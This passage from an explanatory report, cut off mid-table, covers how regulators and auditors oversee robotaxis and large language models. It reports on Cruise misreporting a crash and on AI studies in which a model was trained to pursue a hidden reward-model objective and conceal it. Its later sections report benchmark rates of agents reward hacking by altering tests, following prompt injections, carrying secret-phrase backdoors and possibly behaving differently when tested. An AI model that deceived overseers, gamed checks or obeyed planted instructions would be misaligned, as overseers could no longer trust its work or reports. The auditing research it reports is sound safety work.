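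An inspector reading the code would probably have found a sensible instruction to pull over and many learned parameters for predicting where pedestrians go, and neither would have looked wrong. She might have found the gap by asking the designers how the car checks that nobody is underneath it before it moves, but reading code is a slow way to arrive at that question about the design.

### Records, permits and staged scenarios

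Investigators could reconstruct the crash because the car had logged what its sensors detected and how its software classified it. IEEE 7001 calls for this kind of detail only at its upper levels. Investigators can use such a log to tell whether a vehicle failed to detect a hazard or detected it but failed to respond. In late 2026, a test vehicle in Singapore turned left while two pedestrians were at the crossing. The authorities obtained its data and established that it had detected both people and was tracking them, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads*. The operator, Grab, paused testing at similar junctions while it reviewed how its vehicles turn left.

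The rules on recording determine how much of this data survives. California law requires an autonomous vehicle to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That would cover most of the approach to the San Francisco crossing but none of the dragging, which came after the collision.

California also requires companies to hold a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV can withdraw that permit. Rules adopted in April 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations without stopping the rest, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

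Companies can test dangerous situations in simulation without waiting for them to occur on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

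But a scenario test covers only situations that somebody has thought of or that have already happened. Koopman reports that when investigators asked Cruise's staff about tracking a pedestrian through a collision like the one in San Francisco, some called it "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical".

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries used safety cases long before driverless cars existed, and some developers of language models now write them too.

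One small part of a robotaxi's safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a collision, the car will not injure anyone by moving |
| Argument | It moves only if its sensors confirm that nobody is under or beside it, or if a remote operator has checked |
| Evidence | Results of staged collisions with dummies in different positions; a map of the sensors' blind spots; records of how quickly operators respond |

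A reviewer can challenge this argument without reading the software. If the map shows that the laser sensors cannot detect objects close to the car's body, as was largely true of Cruise's car, the first half of the argument fails and safety depends on the remote operator. Cruise's operators connected only when the car was already moving. The company would have to change the design or find better evidence, and it could do either before anyone got hurt.

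UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It lists hazards and weaknesses that a developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. It also requires an independent assessment and calls for the company to keep comparing the safety case with what happens on the road. It does not prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

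The developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so the developer has reason to look harder for supporting evidence than for counterexamples. A list of hazards reduces this problem but does not remove it. Waymo decides whether each new release is ready by testing it against acceptance criteria and uses a safety case to justify that process. It treats its crash statistics as a later check on whether the process worked.

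### How many miles are enough

Crash statistics can be that check only if a fleet has driven far enough. The 3/n rule for clean tests shows how far that is, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that a car has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so

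(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore

p ≈ 3/n

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. They treated each mile as a trial and took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Meeting it would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers, and showing that they were slightly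 safer would take billions of miles.

The mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* includes the objection that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds a driverless car without extensive precautions, so a better question is how much the miles add to the engineers' existing confidence. The objection is reasonable, and it gives the safety case a role that mileage cannot fill, which is to justify that initial confidence. Without separate evidence for it, the calculation will mostly reproduce the engineers' optimism.

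The bound also assumes that p stays the same, which may not hold when a company changes the software. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new release every two months, so each release covers about 35 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would rule out only death rates more than about eight times the human rate. If the company adds up the miles from all releases, it is assuming that no update made the car more dangerous. Engineers can defend that assumption for a small change to the display, but a retrained pedestrian model needs fresh tests.

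Conditions matter in the same way. Miles on dry streets in Phoenix are weak evidence about snow in Chicago, however many there are.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the RAND result requires no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been involved in some. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has driven too few miles for the result to be statistically significant. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance.

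Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. Waymo's analysts used police reports and mileage data from the areas where its cars operate to calculate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. They gave more weight to the streets where the cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city. They counted every crash involving a Waymo travelling on the road, whoever was at fault. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82 per cent fewer both for crashes with any injury and for those in which an airbag deployed. The reductions in injury crashes differ by type of crash.

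| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

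About half of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear. Waymo leaves questions of fault to the courts, so the table does not distinguish crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front from those in which a tailgating driver hit the Waymo.

The result for serious injuries is the most striking and the least certain, because it rests on about 3 Waymo crashes against an expected 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction could plausibly be about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious cases would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

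The 82 per cent reduction for all injuries includes an adjustment for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that people do not report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's analysts raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The company acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

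These results agree with an earlier analysis by Waymo's staff, which passed peer review in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the main findings of that analysis were 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

### An outside analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports from its own study that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

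The researchers first had to make the two sets of crashes comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report incidents as trivial as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, which human drivers rarely report. After removing duplicates and irrelevant records, the researchers had 736 crashes involving several companies, and they kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo, so the main result depends on how they judged a fairly small number of incidents.

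The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own analysis found 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they cover different years and different kinds of crash, and because Waymo weighted its human benchmark by location. But a reader who saw only one figure would get a very different idea of how the cars perform there from a reader who saw only the other.

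The IIHS study is an independent analysis, but its data came from the companies, in the form of their crash reports and mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. The other companies did not disclose their mileage, so their crash rates could not be calculated.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Jacobs raises this point about the IIHS study in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. Those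 recent models have better safety equipment than the average car, but their drivers can still be drunk, so the study answers only part of the objection.

Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. Crashes at lower speeds cause less injury. Waymo's weighting by location should correct for some of this difference. Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but the weighting does not correct for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

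Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, and a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction.

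Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than it is. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

In a message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Koopman argued that an overall crash rate can hide "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving in particular situations or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. This criticism is harder to answer by collecting data from more miles of driving.

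### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's crash comparisons cover only surface streets because the company has driven few miles on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. After a software update, it started returning to freeways at the end of July, Freedom Bunker reports.

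The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states but continued its service on city streets.

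None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a crash database would not have included them. They were still dangerous, because people work in closed lanes. The DMV could act because its permits do not require it to wait for a crash. Under the new rules, it could ban the cars from freeways while still allowing them on streets where they appear to be safer than human drivers.

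On the same day as its new recall for closed lanes, Waymo filed a second recall over a crash in May. A police officer had waved one of its cars to a stop at an intersection. Cross-traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. As in the Cruise crash, the software stopped taking account of a person its sensors had lost. Engineers at one company could have learned from the other's crash only because the reports on it were public.

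### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise had recordings of the dragging from the start. Its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about it almost immediately, and its crisis team worked it out early the next morning. The company then failed to make it clear to regulators.

Cruise said it had tried to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that internet problems had cut it short (Electrek, 2024). Its staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). The DMV said it learned what had happened from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (date from Luu's condensed version of the investigators' report).

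The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise paid to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise had deceived them on purpose, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). But in November 2024 Cruise itself admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

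In its public summary, released with the law firm's report, Cruise wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. The engineering report published at the same time found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

Cruise's fines were small: $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Losing its permits did far more damage to the company. Cruise replaced much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its workforce (Fortune, 2024), and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

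Crash statistics, safety cases and permit decisions all start from records the company holds. IEEE's substitutes for inspection do not help if the company leaves out the worst part of the evidence. In this case, people reported inaccurately on what the car's accurate log showed. A regulator is less likely to be misled if it receives the raw log directly than if it receives a summary or watches a video over a call.

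### Federal, international and British rules

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five, and brought the damage threshold for minor crashes closer to the one for human drivers. Companies still do not have to report how many miles they drive, or whether a person was supervising. IIHS considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Adding mileage would be an easy improvement, since every operator already knows how many miles it drives.

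Federal law does not require a company to get approval for its driving software before putting a car on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. States such as California therefore largely decide who may operate automated vehicles.

Many other countries approve vehicles before sale under United Nations rules. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires a recorder that logs when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. These records show whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the car acted as it did. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for driverless vehicles and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June.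 The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety case and an audited safety management system, and to report on how their vehicles perform after sale.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government plans to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027. The government planned to let companies run small driverless taxi and bus services under permits from spring 2026. The act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons. That standard is also harder to test, because nobody collects crash rates for careful drivers alone.

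The act also deals with the conduct that Cruise admitted. Once the relevant sections are in force, it will be a crime for a company to withhold information about a vehicle's safety from the authorities or to give them false information about it, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also name an individual who is responsible for that information and can be prosecuted if it is false.

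## Large language models whose developers cannot read their logic

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, and it is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody wrote the rules by which it answers a question, and its developer cannot read them in its parameters. The developer therefore often cannot explain an answer by citing a design decision. Cruise's engineers could do so when their robotaxi drove on after the crash, because its designers had decided that it should get out of traffic. A large language model would stay opaque even if the company had no secrets and every regulator employed experts.

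### Known arithmetic, unknown reasons

A language model turns each token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers, which multiply them by parameters and combine the results. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

As with the bank's neural network, anyone who has a large language model's parameters can reproduce each step of its calculation. Reading 100 billion parameters at one per second would take about 3,000 years, but the main obstacle is that a single parameter has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on all the others. In the bank's loan formula, by contrast, the number 10 meant ten points for each year at an address. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports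 that researchers understand the mathematics of a network exactly, but not why it produces the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to diagnose a fault or certify that a model is safe.

A neuron computes one number from the output of the layer before it. Neurons are the obvious units to study, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In one image classifier, a neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

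Asking the model for its reasons is easier but unreliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. Some components estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The explanation was fluent but did not describe how the model had computed the sum, so it would not meet IEEE 7001's requirement of honesty.

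### What an auditor can do with more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need to see more than a model's answers. As far as the public knew at the time, companies that let outsiders test their leading models gave them black-box access and limited documentation.

Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that a secret phrase of five tokens switches off its safeguards. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, and a tester who tried a million per second would need hundreds of billions of years to try them all. Testers can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but they need further assumptions to prove from a finite set of queries that a model has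 none.

Black-box access also hides which part of a product is responsible for its behaviour. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter blocked it, a thief who copies the model without the filter could get the answer.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each internal number changed slightly. She can use them to choose which word of a prompt to replace next, and so search systematically for harmful prompts. These searches often find prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on openly available models, then using the same prompts on the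 closed ones. An official auditor without white-box access may therefore have weaker tools than an attacker who prepares on a similar open model.

White-box access also helps auditors test claims that a model does not do something. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. She can compare answers, but that only gives her examples. If she can examine the model's internal activity, she can train a simple classifier to detect the user's politics from it. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers this way, though a different classifier might still succeed.

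The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often retain the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by fine-tuning models on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who does the same learns what someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could get from it.

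Outside-the-box information, such as training records and internal test results, helps an auditor learn things she cannot learn by querying the model or examining its parameters. If she learns that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from one country, she knows which biases to look for. She can also see from the company's test results what it has already checked, and spend her time on something else. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked.

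Cen and Alur, who treated black-box access as the minimum for an audit, might accept all of this. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues mainly from what each method can do in principle and in laboratory studies. It acknowledges that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis to large models. Experiments have begun to test how much auditors gain from more access in practice.

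### Access without handing over the model

The usual objection to white-box access is that the model's parameters might leak. A competitor could then use them, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose ways to let auditors run white-box tests while the parameters stay on the company's servers.

One option is an interface through which auditors submit tests. The company's computers run them on the real model and return only the results. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. The company therefore needs a way to object to a particular request, and someone else has to rule on the objection. This process resembles the EU procedure for trade secrets in the case about the €10 phone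 contract.

Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person. Financial auditing offers a legal model, with confidentiality clauses, common standards and rules against conflicts of interest. Companies already trust their own researchers, whom competitors regularly try to recruit, with the same material. An on-site auditor adds a fairly small risk by comparison, though every additional person with access adds some.

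### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had deliberately given a model an undesirable objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to find it.

The objective concerned reward models. Developers often train a chatbot by having a second network, the reward model, score its answers, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has a flaw, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including one in which reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They trained the language model on artificial documents that described the flaws as real discoveries, and then trained it to exploit most of the flaws.

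Marks and colleagues kept some flaws out of the second stage as a check. The model exploited these too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had apparently learned a general objective of producing whatever reward models score highly, rather than a list of separate habits. They also trained it not to disclose the objective when asked.

Four teams then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

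The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal something, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of simpler parts. If x is the list of numbers inside the model at some point, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

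Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training penalises errors in the approximation and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. An auditor who sees the model put chocolate in a savoury dish can check which features are active at that moment. If one of them is also strong in passages about reward models, she can search the training data for similar passages.

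The experiment shows that an audit can find an objective that a model conceals, but it is much weaker evidence about which kind of access matters. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that the black-box team was the one that failed. The teams also differed in their members and skills. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of white-box access from that of outside-the-box information. The data probably helped a great deal, because it contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A real objective that emerged by accident might leave no such documents.

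The experiment also had no ordinary model for comparison, so it did not measure how often auditors would report an objective that did not exist.

In a second study, researchers who knew the answer compared eight techniques. One of those that needed the fewest resources was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. In that role it revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. An auditor can do this without access to the model's parameters, but needs more control over the conversation's format than an ordinary chat window allows.

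### More models and automated auditors

Later experiments replaced the human teams with software, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same altered model to an AI agent that could question it and use interpretability tools. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. When a second agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. A single failed audit of this kind would therefore be very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

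*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. An automated auditor investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the auditor did best with black-box tools, in particular other models that generated varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the auditor's results, perhaps because it used them badly or misread their output.

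This result suggests that more access does not always produce better audits. It does not show that auditors should have less access, since an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method. But a law that gave auditors a model's parameters without the time, computing power or expertise to analyze them might achieve little.

*AuditBench* also found that models were much easier to audit when researchers had implanted a behaviour by training them on documents about it rather than on examples of it. The 2025 experiment had relied heavily on documents, so its three successes may make auditing look easier than it is.

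### How readable networks are becoming

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal activity means. If it succeeded completely, overseers could inspect a language model in the full sense of IEEE's first sentence. It has had partial successes. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the features helped cause the answer. But they estimated that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

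Sparse autoencoders only approximate the model, so they may leave out the part that matters. Common summary measures of their quality can also be misleading, because autoencoders can score well on them even when the model has random parameters and has learned nothing.

Recent work suggests that researchers may not always need this extra layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could trace a model's behaviour to about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable, and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. This count treats positive and negative activity separately, so a neuron that signals one thing when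 positive and another when negative does not count as mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

If these findings hold for the largest models, auditors could work with the model itself instead of an approximation of it, but they would still be some way from reading its logic. If a decision passed through 20 neurons and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being understandable, the chance that all 20 were understandable would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Knowing what each neuron responds to also would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a particular answer. A complete account would also have to include attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

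Interpretability methods can provide evidence for or against a specific suspicion about a model, but they cannot yet establish that it contains nothing harmful. Overseers therefore have to rely mostly on tests of behaviour.

### What behavioural tests measure

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or handling email with little supervision. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results on how such agents behave. It covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Most public data on model safety had come from the models' developers.

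One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model passes a check without doing the task. An agent asked to repair a program might alter the test that the program keeps failing. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

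Differences that large can help a company choose a model, and nobody had to inspect the models' parameters to find them. Small rates still matter. Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8 per cent would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

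The rates are harder to generalize to new situations. Running the same 25 scenarios thousands of times gives a precise figure for those scenarios but adds no new ones. By the 3/n rule, even a model that never cheated in 25 situations drawn at random might cheat in about one situation in eight. Gray Swan presumably chose its scenarios because they offer a chance to cheat, so they are not a random sample of ordinary work.

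Another benchmark can therefore give quite different figures. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published one called CheatBench, which IT Brew covered in October 2026 in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The versions of Grok and Gemini may differ between the two columns.

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% | 78% |
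| Gemini | 62.8% | 75% |

Of these models, the same one cheats least on both benchmarks. A regulator setting a limit of, say, 10 per cent would also have to specify the benchmark, because Opus 5.5 would pass one and fail the other.

Testers also have to recognise cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to read the records of other models' behaviour in its evaluations. UK AISI calls the results lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of the cheating and reports a rate of 4 per cent, the true rate is 5 per cent. The American standards agency NIST had people confirm each case that its software flagged, which removes false positives but does not find the cases the software missed.

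Undetected cheating makes a model look both more capable and more honest than it is. NIST describes agents that solved a test problem by using information they would not have had in real use. An overseer who trusted the score would credit the model with a skill it had not shown.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it does, even thousands of passed tests would not support a firm conclusion about its behaviour in use.

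The tracker covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed such instructions in 2.3 per cent of cases within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did so in 94.3 per cent. Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and examine its internals, but this has not made it hard to manipulate. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings itself, but it has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, so it is not fully independent of the companies it tests.

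### Rules already in law

Laws on the most advanced models have developed quickly since 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four elements that state and international rules have in common: a safety framework, some public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The developer carries out all four itself. The rules differ much more over who else may test the model and what those testers may see.

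The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, with some exemptions for open models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise. Their providers must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by attacking them.

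A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. It publishes summaries only where needed to deal with the risks. The company must bring in independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording is broad enough to cover white-box tests. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

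California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and issue a transparency report before they release a new frontier model. It concerns catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* defines as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Brookings lists independent assessments among the contents of a framework. But the statute only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it uses none. The law does not give anyone outside the company a right to examine the model.

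New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53. It requires developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments but does not require outside tests. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee developers.

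### Proposals before Congress

No federal law sets comparable duties, but members of Congress have proposed several bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on private verifiers whom the Commerce Department would license. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the July version would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. The very largest would also need verifiers to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is a much more demanding check because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. PolicyRisk reports that this second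 check would take place at least every six months and that verifiers would get timely access to "unredacted materials". That phrase certainly covers documents, but a company might dispute whether it covers parameters.

The bill also defines a critical safety incident broadly. The definition includes theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over the model, and certain cases in which the model deceives its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that most of these count even if no one is harmed. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally supported the revision so far. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

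The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent verifiers but would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Representative Celeste Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, describes this as "an outside set of eyes" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The government's power to order a halt in an emergency would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not start for 18 months.

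An older Senate bill, proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, is the most explicit about model internals. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced models before release. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only Congress could change that threshold, so the bill could fail to cover capable models as developers learn to train them with less computation.

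| Law or bill | Safety framework | Outside testing | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
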